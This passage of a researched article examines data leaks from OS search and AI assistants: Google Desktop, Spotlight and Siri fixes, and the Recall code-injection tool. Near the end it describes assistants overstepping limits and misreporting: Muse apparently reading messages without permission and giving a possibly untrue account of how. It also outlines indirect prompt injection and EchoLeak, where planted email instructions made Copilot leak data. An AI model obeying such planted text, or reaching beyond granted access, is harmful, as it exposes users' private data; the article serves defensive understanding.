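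A hostile website could exploit this with a Java applet, a small program that many browsers of the time ran automatically. The browser's sandbox stopped applets from reading files and let them contact only the server they came from. In the researchers' attack, the applet sent its own server a request that looked like a Google search passing through an intermediary. Google Desktop added the snippets to the reply, and the applet read them and sent them to the attacker. The attacker could keep trying new search terms until the user closed the browser. If the user kept passwords in a file, a snippet might contain one.

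This attack was easier to launch than the one on Quick Look because the victim only had to visit a web page. It also exposed pieces of the files themselves, but the attacker had to guess useful search terms, while Quick Look returned its whole list at once.

#### Safe parts, unsafe combination

The applet followed the sandbox's rules, and Google Desktop worked as intended when it added local results to what looked like a search. Combining the two caused the leak. Nielson and colleagues call this a composition effect and consider such effects among the hardest problems in secure software. Developers have to consider every combination because a single bad one is enough for an attacker.

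The number of feature combinations grows quickly. A system with 100 features has 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs, and adding one more feature creates another 100. Most pairs don't interact, but somebody has to know which ones do. Sploitlight involved one such pair, importers and the system log, which are each useful but together let protected files leak.

Google's response also shows that a fix can close one route to the data and still leave the data within reach. In October 2004, before the Rice team's work, a researcher named Ley found a way to put a script into Google's results page and read the snippets. Google then began filtering out such scripts, but the snippets were still in the page, so the Rice team looked for other ways to get a script there. On their own wireless network, they intercepted the page on its way to the browser and added a script that read the snippets. An attacker could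 have done the same to a stranger on a shared café network.

Nielson and colleagues proposed five remedies. Google could leave out the snippets, stop mixing local and web results, show the snippets as images, put them in a separate frame, or change how the program intercepted web traffic. Google chose the frame. Browsers prevent a script from one site from reading a frame from another, so neither the applet nor an added script could see the local results. The team concluded that this stopped both attacks, provided the browser enforced that rule, but thought keeping local and web results entirely apart would be a more cautious design.

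### What Apple changed in Spotlight and Siri

The table groups 14 flaws by type of fix. Apple fixed them between December 2024 and July 2026, and each could expose private data through Spotlight or Siri. Apple filed Sploitlight under logging, but the table lists it under Spotlight because the attack used a Spotlight importer.

| Type of fix | Spotlight | Siri | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log or data redaction | March 2025 (Sploitlight), March 2026 | March 2025 (two flaws) | 4 |
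| Sandbox restriction | December 2024, November 2025 | None | 2 |
| Permission check | March 2026, May 2026 | March 2025 | 3 |
| Code signing | None | None | 0 |
| Fewer options on a locked device | None | March 2025 | 1 |
| Memory error corrected | July 2026 | None | 1 |
| Not classified | February 2026 | July 2026 (two flaws) | 3 |
| **Total** | **8** | **6** | **14** |

This list is only a sample. It includes only one flaw from 2024 and omits macOS 27 and 27.2, which together fixed hundreds of flaws, some of which may have been in Spotlight or Siri. The latest release, 27.2.1 of 9 November 2026, seems to have fixed none in either. According to Schock's *macOS 27.2.1* (2026), the release's eight Mac fixes were in Bluetooth, AirPlay, Messages and three less familiar components. MacRumors' *Here's What Apple Fixed in iOS 27.2.1 and macOS 27.2.1* (2026) reports that most of the flaws involved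 AirPlay and Bluetooth.

Log redaction addresses two different faults. In Sploitlight, a hostile importer deliberately wrote a file's contents to the log. One of the Siri flaws needed no hostile plug-in. Apple fixed it by "not logging contents of text fields" (Rapid7, 2025), so its own software had apparently been logging what people typed. Apple fixed the other Siri flaw by redacting sensitive information, according to Rapid7's *OS X update for Siri (CVE-2025-24217)* (2025), though the entry doesn't mention a log. Apple can correct its own careless logging fairly easily because it controls the program that writes the entry. To stop a hostile importer, it has to anticipate everything the importer might cause any program to write.

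Like the Quick Look fix, the fixes for Siri's permission and locked-device flaws limit who can get an answer. The permission flaw let an app list the devices signed in to the user's Apple Account, according to Rapid7's *OS X update for Siri (CVE-2025-24248)* (2025). The locked-device flaw, described in Rapid7's *OS X update for Siri (CVE-2025-24198)* (2025), let someone holding the device use Siri to access private data. Apple fixed it by offering fewer options while the device is locked.

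Sixteen months later, Apple fixed a Siri flaw that could let someone with a locked device access contacts and photos, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches Everything (July 2026)* (2026). The flaw may have been an unrelated mistake, or a new feature may have reopened an old gap. An assistant that answers from the lock screen has to check whether a stranger may have the answer to each kind of request, and each new ability adds more kinds to check.

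No fix in the sample involves code signing, although the lack of signature checks on importers was one of the Microsoft researchers' main criticisms. At least six of the 14 fixes restricted what a component could write or do, and none of their descriptions mentions a change in who may supply an importer.

The table's categories are less distinct than they appear. Apple described both flaws in the sandbox row as permissions issues and fixed them with sandbox restrictions. The two Spotlight flaws in the permission row could have had similar fixes.

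### What the count can't show

The count of 14 flaws depends heavily on what Apple chooses to publish and how hard people look, so it doesn't show that Spotlight is getting less secure or that it is worse than other software.

Apple's notices are short. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches Everything, Again*, on the November 2025 updates, calls the descriptions "very sparse". For Quick Look, Apple reused a sentence about an authorization issue and "improved state management" that it had used three months earlier for flaws in three other components. According to Apple's notice for macOS 26.6, those flaws let an app escape its sandbox, bypass the user's privacy settings or read sensitive data. The repeated sentence doesn't show whether the underlying mistakes had anything in common.

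Even the person who found a flaw may not recognise it when it is listed. In *macOS 27.2*, Tsai (2026) quotes the developer Jeff Johnson, who wanted to know whether one of the listed flaws was an email privacy problem he had reported. He emailed Apple's security team and learned that it now takes reports only through a web form, which had no place for his question. He suspects that the flaw he reported never got a CVE number because he hadn't used the form. If he is right, a count of CVEs misses some flaws Apple knows about.

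A single discovery can also add several flaws to the total. In July 2026, Apple listed three flaws, in three components, that let a malicious ZIP archive get past the check on downloaded software. SANS Internet Storm Center thought all three appeared to be a single problem that researchers had described earlier that week, but found no confirmation.

The number of flaws listed for a release can also change after it ships. In May 2026, 9to5Mac reported that Apple had added entries, including one for Siri, to its notice for iOS 26, which it had released eight months earlier. A count made before the update would have missed the Siri flaw, so recent releases may look safer now than they will in a year.

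The largest distortion is the recent rise in flaws of every kind.

| Apple updates | Distinct flaws fixed | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 110 | SANS Internet Storm Center |
| May 2026 | 84 | SANS Internet Storm Center |
| July 2026 | 187 | SANS Internet Storm Center |
| September 2026 | 273 | Zero Day Initiative |
| October 2026 | At least 329 | Mendes |

SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches Everything* describes the May figure as about average for such an update. The October total, reported by Mendes (2026) in *Apple addressed 329 unique security vulnerabilities across today’s updates*, was almost four times as high. *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026), from Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of software flaws, attributes the September figure to people using AI to find flaws. MacTechNews' *macOS 27.2 und iOS 27.2* gives the same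 explanation for October. Neither gives the number of flaws that AI helped to find, but a sudden decline in the quality of Apple's code would be a hard way to explain such a large rise within a few months.

At least three of the 187 flaws in July were in Spotlight or Siri. At the same share, about five of the 329 flaws fixed in October would have been in those components (329 × 3 ÷ 187 ≈ 5.3). Someone who compared only the search components would see a two-thirds increase, even if those components were no worse and researchers were searching everything more thoroughly.

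The totals also depend on what each source includes. For October, *「macOS」にセキュリティ更新* (2026), from the Japanese security news site Security NEXT, lists 263 flaws for macOS 27.2, 213 for macOS 26.7.2 and 197 for macOS 15.8.2. These add up to 673, but only 299 are distinct because many flaws affect more than one version. Mendes's higher figure also covers phones, watches and other products.

The count also gives every flaw equal weight. Apple doesn't publish severity scores, and two days after the September release, 139 of the 273 flaws had no score from the public databases that assign them. The scores that do exist may not help much in judging privacy risk. Rapid7 gives a 5 both to the Siri flaw that exposed sensitive user data and to the one that exposed a list of the user's devices. Most people would find the first much more worrying, but the published descriptions don't reveal which data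 it exposed or whether anyone exploited it.

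## Why could other software still read Windows Recall data after the redesign?

Windows Recall saves pictures of the screen and makes them searchable. It encrypts its store and decrypts the contents inside an enclave, but it then sends them to an ordinary process for display. Other software running under the same user's account can get into that process. When a researcher demonstrated this leak, Microsoft said Recall was working as designed. Apple, by contrast, treats a leak from its search system to other software as a security flaw and tries to fix it.

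### The first version

Microsoft revealed Recall in May 2024. Before it reached customers, Alexander Hagenah, a security specialist, released TotalRecall, a tool that copied everything in Recall's main database. "The database is unencrypted. It's all plain text," he says in the June 2024 article *This Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected by Windows’ New Recall*. He wanted to show what was possible while Microsoft still had time to change the design.

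The security researcher Kevin Beaumont obtained Recall and found that it saved screenshots in the user's own folders, extracted their text and stored the text in a standard database file. Any program running as the user could open that file without breaking any protections. In his demonstration, a search immediately found a WhatsApp chat and a PDF that had been on the screen six months earlier.

Beaumont also tried common data-stealing malware on a PC with Recall. Microsoft's built-in antivirus program took over ten minutes to react, and by then his Recall data was "already long gone" (quoted by the developer Simon Willison, 2024).

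Within weeks, Microsoft announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (7 June 2024) that it had encrypted the search database and that Recall would decrypt snapshots only when the user signed in. Six days later it restricted the feature to members of its test programme, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security* (2026). Microsoft described the enclave design that September. In April 2025 it released the rebuilt Recall to owners of Copilot+ PCs, who now had to turn the feature on themselves.

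### How TotalRecall Reloaded gets the data

Hagenah then tested the new version and looked at where the data goes after the enclave decrypts it. His second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded (2026), accesses the data there. He had no complaint about the encryption or the enclave itself.

Suppose the photo-renaming tool from the earlier examples is running on a Windows PC, and its author wants the user's Recall history. The tool can't decrypt the store itself, but it can get the contents after a sign-in:

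1. The user opens Recall and signs in with Windows Hello.
2. The enclave returns decrypted results to Recall's background service.
3. The service passes the results to the display process, which draws the timeline on the screen. The pictures and text are now in that process's memory in readable form.
4. The photo tool puts its own code into the display process. The code can read whatever arrives there.

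The last step is called code injection, and Windows doesn't treat it as suspicious in itself. By default, a program can open the same user's other ordinary processes, and debuggers and some accessibility tools depend on this. A developer can restrict this access for a particular process. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, Microsoft had not done so for Recall's display process, which also had no sandbox and didn't check that all the code it loaded was genuine.

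The injected code can send its own requests to Recall through the same interfaces that the display process uses. These requests seem to come from the program that is supposed to make them, so Recall returns the data. The tool can therefore collect the whole history, not just the snapshots the user looks at, even during a session in which the user looked up a single web page.

The enclave can't easily distinguish a user's request from one made by malware. In guidance for developers, Microsoft's security engineers warn that an enclave cannot trust anything that comes from the process hosting it. An enclave that follows this advice will reject malformed requests, but a properly formed request for last month's snapshots looks the same whether it came from the user or from malware.

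Hagenah summed up the problem as "The vault is solid. The delivery truck is not."

The tool still needs the user to sign in. It can wait until the user opens Recall, or it can open Recall itself so that the sign-in prompt appears. A careful user might cancel an unexpected prompt, but someone who signs in to a PC with their face several times a day may well go along with it. The sign-in is useful against a thief or a remote intruder because it proves that the user is at the computer, but it doesn't prove that the user wanted to see three months of their own history.

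A second researcher, Beaumont, reported a similar result on 11 March 2026, before Hagenah published his tool. He wrote that "you can just read the database as a user process", that the database held fields for tracking the user's activity that Microsoft hadn't disclosed, and that no security software raised an alert. CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026) treats this as a separate test that reached much the same conclusion. Beaumont's short post doesn't explain his method or mention a sign-in, so it supports Hagenah's general finding more than the details.

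### What reportedly worked without a sign-in

Most of the history stays locked until the user signs in, but Hagenah found some exceptions. The table is based on an account by the technology site Ars Technica, which Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database* quotes at length.

| Action by software running as the user | Sign-in needed? |
|---|---|
| Reading stored snapshots from days or months ago | Yes |
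| Reading the text that Recall extracted from them | Yes |
| Getting the most recent snapshot | No |
| Reading some metadata about the database | No |
| Deleting the entire store | No |

iTnews describes the third item more loosely, as extracting "screenshots". The narrower version seems safer to rely on, because Hagenah himself says that the enclave won't decrypt anything without Windows Hello.

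Access to the latest snapshot probably adds little to what malware can already do, because an ordinary Windows program can take a similar screenshot at almost any time. The access matters more because it indicates that the sign-in requirement has gaps.

Deletion exposes no data, but it lets malware destroy a record that might have helped an investigator work out what happened on the PC, for example after a break-in at a company. The user could also lose months of history to malware written only to do damage.

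Microsoft's public replies don't address these exceptions separately. iTnews presents them as findings outside Hagenah's main report to the company, so Microsoft's verdict on that report may not cover them. GeekWire adds that Hagenah has told Microsoft about other vulnerabilities and won't publish the details until the company fixes them, so outsiders can't judge how serious they are.

### Why Microsoft says it isn't a vulnerability

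Hagenah sent his report to Microsoft's Security Response Center on 6 March 2026, with the tool's full source code and build instructions. Microsoft opened a case nine days later and closed it on 3 April, after deciding that the behaviour was not a vulnerability. He then published the tool.

Microsoft gave three reasons, partly to Hagenah and partly in a statement from David Weston, its corporate vice president for security:

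- The behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall".
- It doesn't bypass a security boundary, and the access to the data isn't unauthorised.
- The authorisation expires after a while, and Recall limits repeated requests, so malicious queries can have only a limited effect.

Commentators often give a fourth reason, that Windows has no security boundary between programs running as the same user. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* describes Microsoft's position as trusting anyone who has logged in as themselves. This is a fair account of how Windows usually works, and it helps explain the second reason. But Microsoft does not say this as plainly in its quoted statements, and its official list of security boundaries is less clear on the point than the commentators are.

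Hagenah replies that Microsoft promised more than this. When Microsoft relaunched Recall, it said the new design would restrict malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, which is what his tool does. He wrote that he is worried because Microsoft says this is "by design".

Both sides rely on the same document, Microsoft's architecture post from September 2024, so it's worth comparing its wording with what the tool did.

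| What Microsoft wrote in 2024 | Comparison with the reported results |
|---|---|
| Processes outside the enclave "never directly receive access to snapshots or encryption keys" | Consistent. The next words say that these processes do receive data after the user authorises it. |
| The program that displays results is "untrusted" | Consistent. Microsoft had disclosed the weak point. |
| The time-out "restricts attempts by latent malware" to ride along with a sign-in | Doubtful. The tool could keep collecting data after the user closed Recall. |
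| Only "what is requested by the user when actively using Recall" leaves the enclave | Inconsistent. The tool requested data that the user had not asked to see. |
| Snapshots are available "only after you authenticate" | Inconsistent, if the tool can get the latest snapshot without a sign-in. |

Microsoft is right that it documented the route. A security engineer who read the whole post in 2024 could have predicted this attack, because the post states that decrypted results go to a program the design treats as untrusted. Microsoft also worded the post cautiously, because restricting an attack is a weaker claim than preventing it.

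The fourth row is harder to defend, because the same post lists as one of its four principles that users are "present and intentional" when they use Recall. When malware downloads a user's history in the background, the user may be present but does not intend the download. Microsoft could answer that any request from a signed-in session counts as the user's request. However, an ordinary buyer would take the post to mean that malware on the PC could not download the history, and on that reading Hagenah is right.

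The third reason, the limit on malicious queries, depends on numbers that Microsoft doesn't give in the post. Suppose that Recall saves 1,000 snapshots a day, the user has kept 90 days of them, each authorisation lasts 15 minutes, and the service releases at most ten snapshots per second:

90 days × 1,000 snapshots = 90,000 snapshots in the store

15 minutes × 60 seconds × 10 snapshots = 9,000 snapshots per sign-in

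With these assumed figures, malware would need ten sign-ins to copy everything. That would slow an attacker considerably if the user opens Recall twice a year, but very little if they open it every day. An attacker who searches for a bank's name first may need only a few dozen snapshots and can get them in seconds. Hagenah says his tool extracts everything Recall has ever captured, so the actual limits evidently didn't stop him. The reports don't include how much data his test store held or how long the copying took.

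### Does Windows separate programs that belong to one user?

Microsoft publishes a list of Windows security boundaries and its rules for deciding which flaws to patch. To qualify for a prompt patch, a flaw must violate the purpose of a boundary or security feature and be severe enough. If it fails either test, Microsoft normally considers fixing it in a later version of Windows instead. "Not a vulnerability" therefore means that Microsoft doesn't owe users a prompt patch, though it may still change the behaviour later.

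One boundary on the list is between processes. Microsoft aims to stop an "unauthorized" process from reading or tampering with the code and data of another. By that standard, Hagenah seems at first to be right, since his tool puts code into a process that belongs to Recall.

The answer depends on what "unauthorized" means. Windows keeps a list of who may open each process, and for an ordinary process the list normally includes the user who started it. A program running as that user is therefore technically authorised to open the process, even if the user doesn't know what the program is doing. Microsoft's decision on Hagenah's report fits this reading.

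ADMIN Magazine's *Security boundaries in Windows* offers another reading, in which one ordinary process gets essentially no access to another's code or data, even if the same user started both. It makes exceptions for routes that the operating system provides on purpose, such as shared memory. Hagenah and Microsoft disagree, roughly, about whether code injection is such a route. Microsoft could end the confusion by adding a sentence to its list about programs run by the same user, but it hadn't done so as of the list's latest revision, in May 2026.

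The enclave boundary also has an exception. Microsoft promises that outside code can't reach an enclave's data "if not explicitly shared". Recall explicitly shares its search results so that users can see them, and the boundary no longer applies to those results once they leave the enclave.

Microsoft's classification is therefore consistent with its own rules. That leaves the question of whether those rules suit a feature like Recall.

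There is a practical argument for focusing security updates on keeping malware off a Windows PC. Malware that runs as the user can already read most of the user's documents, record keystrokes and take screenshots. If Microsoft locked down one display process, the malware could still collect data in these other ways. On this view, it is too late to protect the user once the malware is running.

This argument is weak because Recall increases how much malware can steal. Suppose the malware runs for a day before an antivirus program removes it. If it takes its own screenshots, it gets one day of the user's activity. With the same access, it could instead copy the 90 days of Recall history from the example above, including pages that the user closed long before the infection.

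Apple treated a similar attack as a security flaw. The Spotlight leak that Microsoft's researchers found in 2025 also required software already running as the user, and Apple gave it a CVE and patched it. macOS requires the user's consent before a program can read protected data, so Apple considers a way around that consent a flaw. Windows has no equivalent check for most personal files. The two companies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar attacks, and a count of CVEs will include the Spotlight leak but not the Recall attack.

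### Would the proposed repairs work?

Hagenah told CSO Online that Microsoft could block his technique fairly easily by protecting the display process. In the longer term, he wants Microsoft to keep decrypted content out of unprotected processes.

#### Protecting the display process

Microsoft could block code without an approved signature from loading into the display process, which would stop the injection that Hagenah used. It could also run the display process as a protected process, like Recall's background service, so that the user's other programs couldn't open its memory.

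Either change would make an attack harder, but it wouldn't create a boundary that Microsoft promises to defend. Microsoft lists both protections among the measures that may have limits by design, and it doesn't patch ways around them by default. If Microsoft hardened the display process and someone later reported a way past the new protection, Microsoft could close that report for the same reason it closed the first one.

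iTnews notes that the display process has no sandbox, but adding one would not stop this attack. The sandbox on Microsoft's list limits what the program inside it can reach, so it would help if the display process were the attacker. Here the attacker is a separate program, and ordinary desktop programs do not run in a sandbox.

Recall could also check which program is requesting data before it responds, but simple versions of this check don't work well. Writing about a different part of Windows, Microsoft's engineers concede that checking where a program's file is stored isn't an enforceable boundary, because malicious programs have faked trusted locations. Even a perfect identity check would fail against Hagenah's tool, because its requests come from inside the genuine display process. Recall would need both to identify the requesting program and to ensure that no other code is running inside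 it.

#### Keeping the content protected until it reaches the screen

The deeper fix would change where Recall draws its snapshots. Hagenah suggests either drawing them inside a protected process or using what he calls a compositing model. Normally a program draws its window in its own memory, and Windows combines all the windows into one image for the screen. In the compositing model, the Recall window would contain only an empty frame and some buttons. A trusted part of the system would fill the frame with the snapshot, so the readable image would never enter an ordinary program's memory.

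Windows already protects films in a similar way. A streaming service can mark its video as protected, so that screenshots show a blank area where the film was. Adapting this to a searchable timeline with text and previews would take much more work than switching on an existing protection.

Hagenah calls this the only proper way to close this class of problem. It would remove the main weakness, but a few difficulties would remain:

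- **Screen capture.** Recall would have to block screenshots of its own window, or malware could photograph each snapshot as the user looks at it.
- **False clicks.** Malware that can imitate the mouse and keyboard could try to scroll through the timeline. The enclave would still have to work out whether a person made the request.
- **Copied text.** If the user copies a phone number from an old snapshot into an email, that number has to leave protected memory. Recall could release just the number, but it has to release something.

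Even with these gaps, malware that has to steal snapshots one at a time from a window the user can see would collect far less than malware that can request the whole store in the background.

Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* also calls for an easier step, publishing a threat model that states which attackers the design is meant to stop and which it isn't. A threat model wouldn't protect anyone's data by itself, but the dispute over "restrict" and "unauthorized" arose largely because Microsoft mentioned malware as a threat without saying how much malware it expected Recall to withstand.

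### What has changed since April 2026

Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced any repair to the display process. The BL:UF reviewed the case in late September 2026 and mentions none. When GeekWire asked Microsoft about the future of Recall in April, its representatives pointed to blog posts from 2024 and 2025. Microsoft could have fixed the process without announcing it, since it changes Windows every month and doesn't have to publish a notice for something it doesn't class as a vulnerability. Hagenah's tool is public, so someone with a suitable PC could use it to check for a fix.

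Several other changes are related to the problem but don't solve it. For example, in May 2026 Microsoft added a feature to its list that stops even an administrator from stealing certain encryption keys, but Recall's keys were never the weak point.

Windows is also getting permissions for individual desktop programs. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reported in August that Microsoft was testing controls that could, for example, let a chat app use the microphone but not the browser. The controls had reached the beta version of Windows 11 by 30 October, according to WinFuture's *App-Rechte und Design* (2026). This brings Windows closer to the Mac's approach, in which permissions belong to programs as well as users. The reports describe controls on access to devices and services such as the camera, microphone and location. They don't suggest that Windows will stop one program from accessing another's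 memory, and without that protection, malware could use the permissions granted to another program.

Microsoft may replace or reshape Recall before repairing it. In April, Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks* reported that the company was already rethinking the feature, mainly because it hadn't turned out as intended, and might rename it. In October, testers found an unannounced Microsoft app called Context Vault that saves only what the user chooses to keep. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, reports that Microsoft has considered encryption, a Windows Hello sign-in and per-app access controls, but has confirmed none of them for a public release. He found no evidence that the app will replace Recall. A smaller store would limit what a thief could take, but the thief could still take it in the same way if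 the app decrypted it into an ordinary window.

*Windows 11* (2026), an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten.de dated 9 November, reports that Microsoft apparently plans to extend Recall's rollout after making some changes. GeekWire reported in April that under 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall, so a wider rollout could expose many more people if the display process stays the same.

### How apps keep their windows out of Recall

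Some app developers have blocked Recall from saving their apps' windows rather than wait for a fix. Malware then can't get those windows' contents from Recall later, even if it compromises the process that displays Recall's data.

Signal, an encrypted messaging app, began blocking Recall in May 2025. Its Windows app marks its window as protected content, much as a streaming service marks a film, so Recall captures a blank area instead of the conversation. Beaumont had noticed in 2024 that Recall left out copy-protected video even in browsers where it recorded everything else, and Signal used the same exception to protect messages.

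With this protection on, Windows hides Signal's window from every program that captures the screen, so users can't take ordinary screenshots of their chats, and some screen readers and magnifiers may not work properly. Users can turn it off.

The browser Brave instead reports all its windows to Windows as private, so Recall skips them. Ordinary screenshots still work. Windows Central also lists AdGuard, an ad blocker, among the programs that have added a feature against Recall.

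All of these methods rely on Windows to respect a request from the app. A reader's comment under *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (Schneier, 2025) compares this to relying on "the fox to guard the hen house". The comparison is fair for someone who distrusts Microsoft itself, because an app can't force the operating system to leave its window out of Recall. It doesn't fit malware, since Microsoft has no reason to help a thief and the protected window never enters the store.

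Users can also choose apps and websites to exclude, but this has not always worked. In Beaumont's 2024 test, excluding a website worked in Microsoft's Edge browser but not in Chrome. Recall recorded Firefox and Tor Browser even in private mode. Microsoft later promised that Recall would leave out private browsing, but only in "supported browsers", so users have to know whether theirs is supported.

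The automatic filter for sensitive information is less dependable than a blocked window because it has to recognise which content is sensitive. According to The BL:UF, the technology site The Register tested the filter in August 2025. The filter left out a bank's account numbers and a form for entering card details, but it saved the same bank's homepage and the screens that showed the balance and deposits.

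An app's opt-out from Recall works only on devices where it is turned on. If Signal blocks Recall on one person's PC but a friend has turned the protection off, Recall on the friend's PC may save both sides of their conversation. A message can also appear outside Signal's window, such as in a Windows notification preview, where Signal's block doesn't apply.

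## Can the assistant, or another AI app, send indexed data out?

An AI assistant can send personal data to the wrong place even when every operating system protection works as designed. It has permission to read the data and usually has a way to send it, so an attacker only needs to influence what it does. The assistant's maker may also collect more data than a request requires, and a user can give another company's AI app access to nearly everything on a Mac by granting a single permission.

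An assistant that drafts messages and looks things up online can send data out through those features, so it doesn't need a covert channel like the one a hostile Spotlight importer needed to get data out of its sandbox.

### Instructions hidden in an email

A language model receives its input as one stream of text. That stream can include the user's request, messages that Spotlight found and a web page that the assistant fetched, and the model can't reliably tell instructions from material it should only read. If an email contains an instruction to forward something, the model may follow it as if the user had typed it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants the instructions in something the assistant will read later.

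A stranger can write much of what the model reads. If a user asks "When does my mum land?", the search results may include an email from anyone who knows the user's address. The flight's status comes from a website, and the screen may show a page that somebody else wrote.

An index can also hold the attacker's text until the user asks a related question. In the simplified embeddings from the start, the question about the mother's plane is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose a stranger guesses that the user will ask about a relative's flight and sends an email on that subject.

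| Item in the index | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mum lands Friday at six" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Stranger's email about a mother's plane | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 | 1.00 |

The stranger's email ranks above the real message because the stranger wrote it to match the question. A real system could rank messages from known contacts higher, but Apple hasn't published how the sender affects Spotlight's ranking.

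### Three conditions for theft

Scientific American explains that an attacker can trick an assistant into handing over private data if the assistant can read that data, takes in untrusted content and can transmit information. The developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The theft fails if any one of these conditions is missing, but the new Siri meets all three.

The first is the purpose of the product, and the second is hard to avoid because anyone can send an email. Transmission looks easier to control, at least when the user can review a message before it is sent. In Apple's party-planning demonstration, Siri drafted an invitation and prepared to send it, which gives the user a chance to read the text. But an assistant can also transmit data by opening a web page or loading a picture, and few people would expect to approve each of those actions.

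In 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. They named it EchoLeak. In outline, it had four steps:

1. The attacker sent the victim an email that contained instructions. The victim didn't have to click on anything.
2. Later, the victim asked Copilot about something unrelated.
3. Copilot took in the email along with other material and carried out the instructions.
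4. The stolen data left with an image that the software loaded on its own, and nothing on the screen revealed it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known attack used it. Asking the user to approve outgoing messages would not have helped, because Copilot didn't send any.

Copilot is a cloud assistant that works on emails and documents stored on Microsoft's servers, while Siri searches an index on the device. A local index is safer from someone who breaks into a server, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the assistant can still find the planted email once it arrives on the device. In some ways a cloud assistant is easier to defend. Its maker can fix it for every customer at once, while a fix for phone software doesn't take effect until the owner installs it. The maker can also search server logs for signs of an attack. Apple would have less evidence, because Private Cloud Compute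 is designed not to keep requests.

Natalie Shapira, a security researcher at Northeastern University, told Scientific American that agents give attackers many more openings for prompt injection because a chain of permissions and actions connects the model to many apps. But no independent researcher had tested the new Siri outside Apple's demonstrations when the magazine published the article in June 2026, three months before the release. EchoLeak makes an attack on Siri plausible, but it doesn't show that one would succeed. Apple may have trained its models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, or may restrict what Siri can do after reading it.

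### What Siri sent to Apple in 2025

Data can also leave the device without an attacker when the assistant sends it to its own maker. For *AppleStorm* (2025), Yoav Magid, a researcher at the security company Lumia, intercepted the traffic between Siri on his Mac and Apple's servers. He found no traffic when he said hello or asked for the time, but when he asked about the weather, Siri contacted two Apple servers. He later found several kinds of data in Siri's traffic.

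| What Siri sent | What Magid observed |
|---|---|
| Installed apps related to the question | Weather apps for a weather question, including one inside a virtual Windows PC; email apps for a question about email |
| Location | Coordinates that pointed to the café where he was working |
| Apps that were open | A list of names |
| Details of audio on the Mac | The title of a confidential document from Notion, a note-taking app |
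| Messages dictated to Siri | The text and the recipient's phone number |

The last row matters most. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage use end-to-end encryption, so only the participants' devices can read the messages. When Magid asked Siri to send a WhatsApp message, a copy of the text also went to Apple. The copy didn't go to Private Cloud Compute, so Apple's promises about that system didn't cover it. The copying continued after he turned off the setting that lets Siri learn from WhatsApp.

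Magid then blocked the connection to Apple, and Siri still sent the WhatsApp message, so the Mac evidently didn't need Apple's server to send it. "I'm not quite sure why this communication is necessary," he told CyberScoop (*Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence’s data handling*, 2025).

By his account, he reported the problem to Apple in February 2025, and in March Apple acknowledged it and said it would work on a fix. In July, Apple told him that this was not a privacy issue with Apple Intelligence and attributed the behaviour to other companies' use of SiriKit, Apple's toolkit for connecting apps to Siri. Apple also told CyberScoop that it "respectfully disagrees" with the research and argued that its privacy policies adequately disclose what Siri does.

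Apple's argument about disclosure is strongest for location, because Magid agrees that the Siri policy covers it and that users can turn it off. Its explanation that WhatsApp misused SiriKit is less convincing, because Magid saw the same copying with iMessage, Apple's own service, and with a test app he built by following Apple's documentation.

The study doesn't show that Siri uploaded anyone's index or message history. The copied messages were ones Magid sent through Siri, and messages sent in the ordinary way were unaffected. Lumia sells a product that monitors companies' use of AI, so it benefits from concern about hidden data flows. The test ran on macOS Sequoia, two versions before Siri AI, and the new assistant may handle messages differently.

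Magid also found that the privacy policy covering a request could change with its wording. A question about the weather went to Siri's servers under one policy. The same question with "ask ChatGPT" in front of it went through Apple Intelligence under another, and Siri's servers received a duplicate. A user therefore can't tell where a question will go without knowing which part of Apple's software will answer it.

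Google's Gemini raises a similar problem on Android. The digital rights group EFF examined how Gemini and Apple Intelligence handle chats and didn't always find clear answers about who could access the data. It concluded that when someone writes a message with these tools, the company usually receives at least a temporary copy.

Apple says that if users share device analytics with the company, it may also gather overall trends about the content that Apple Intelligence processes, using techniques meant to keep any one person's content from reaching it.

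### Why Full Disk Access goes around the index

Spotlight doesn't let another company's AI app search the user's messages. But on a Mac, an app with Full Disk Access permission can open the database where Messages stores the originals, so it doesn't need the index.

The app often then sends what it has read to a server, where a large model processes it. This is normal operation for an AI app, although the same transfer by malware would be theft. Apple's rules for Private Cloud Compute don't apply to another company's servers.

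Tsai (2026), a developer, explains in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* why so many apps ask for Full Disk Access. His spam filter needs the user's email but not their texts or browsing history. As of October 2026, macOS offered no way to request only the email, so he had to ask for everything. Users also couldn't see what an app had done with its access.

On an iPhone, no permission lets another company's app read the user's email or iMessage conversations. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, argues that people who also own a Mac have learned from the phone that agreeing to every request is fairly safe, and that they do the same on the Mac, where it exposes almost everything.

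### Did Muse read messages without permission?

Muse, an AI agent that Meta released in September 2026, made this a public issue. The Mac version could work with the user's files, messages, calendar, notes and mail. Within days of the release, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, posted screenshots in which Muse asked him about a conversation he was having in Messages. He said he had never given it access.

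When Aten asked Muse how it got this information, it replied that it had seen "notification previews, not your message history", according to a report by The Verge quoted in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026). Muse gave no good answer when he asked how it received the previews. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because it may be plausible without being true.

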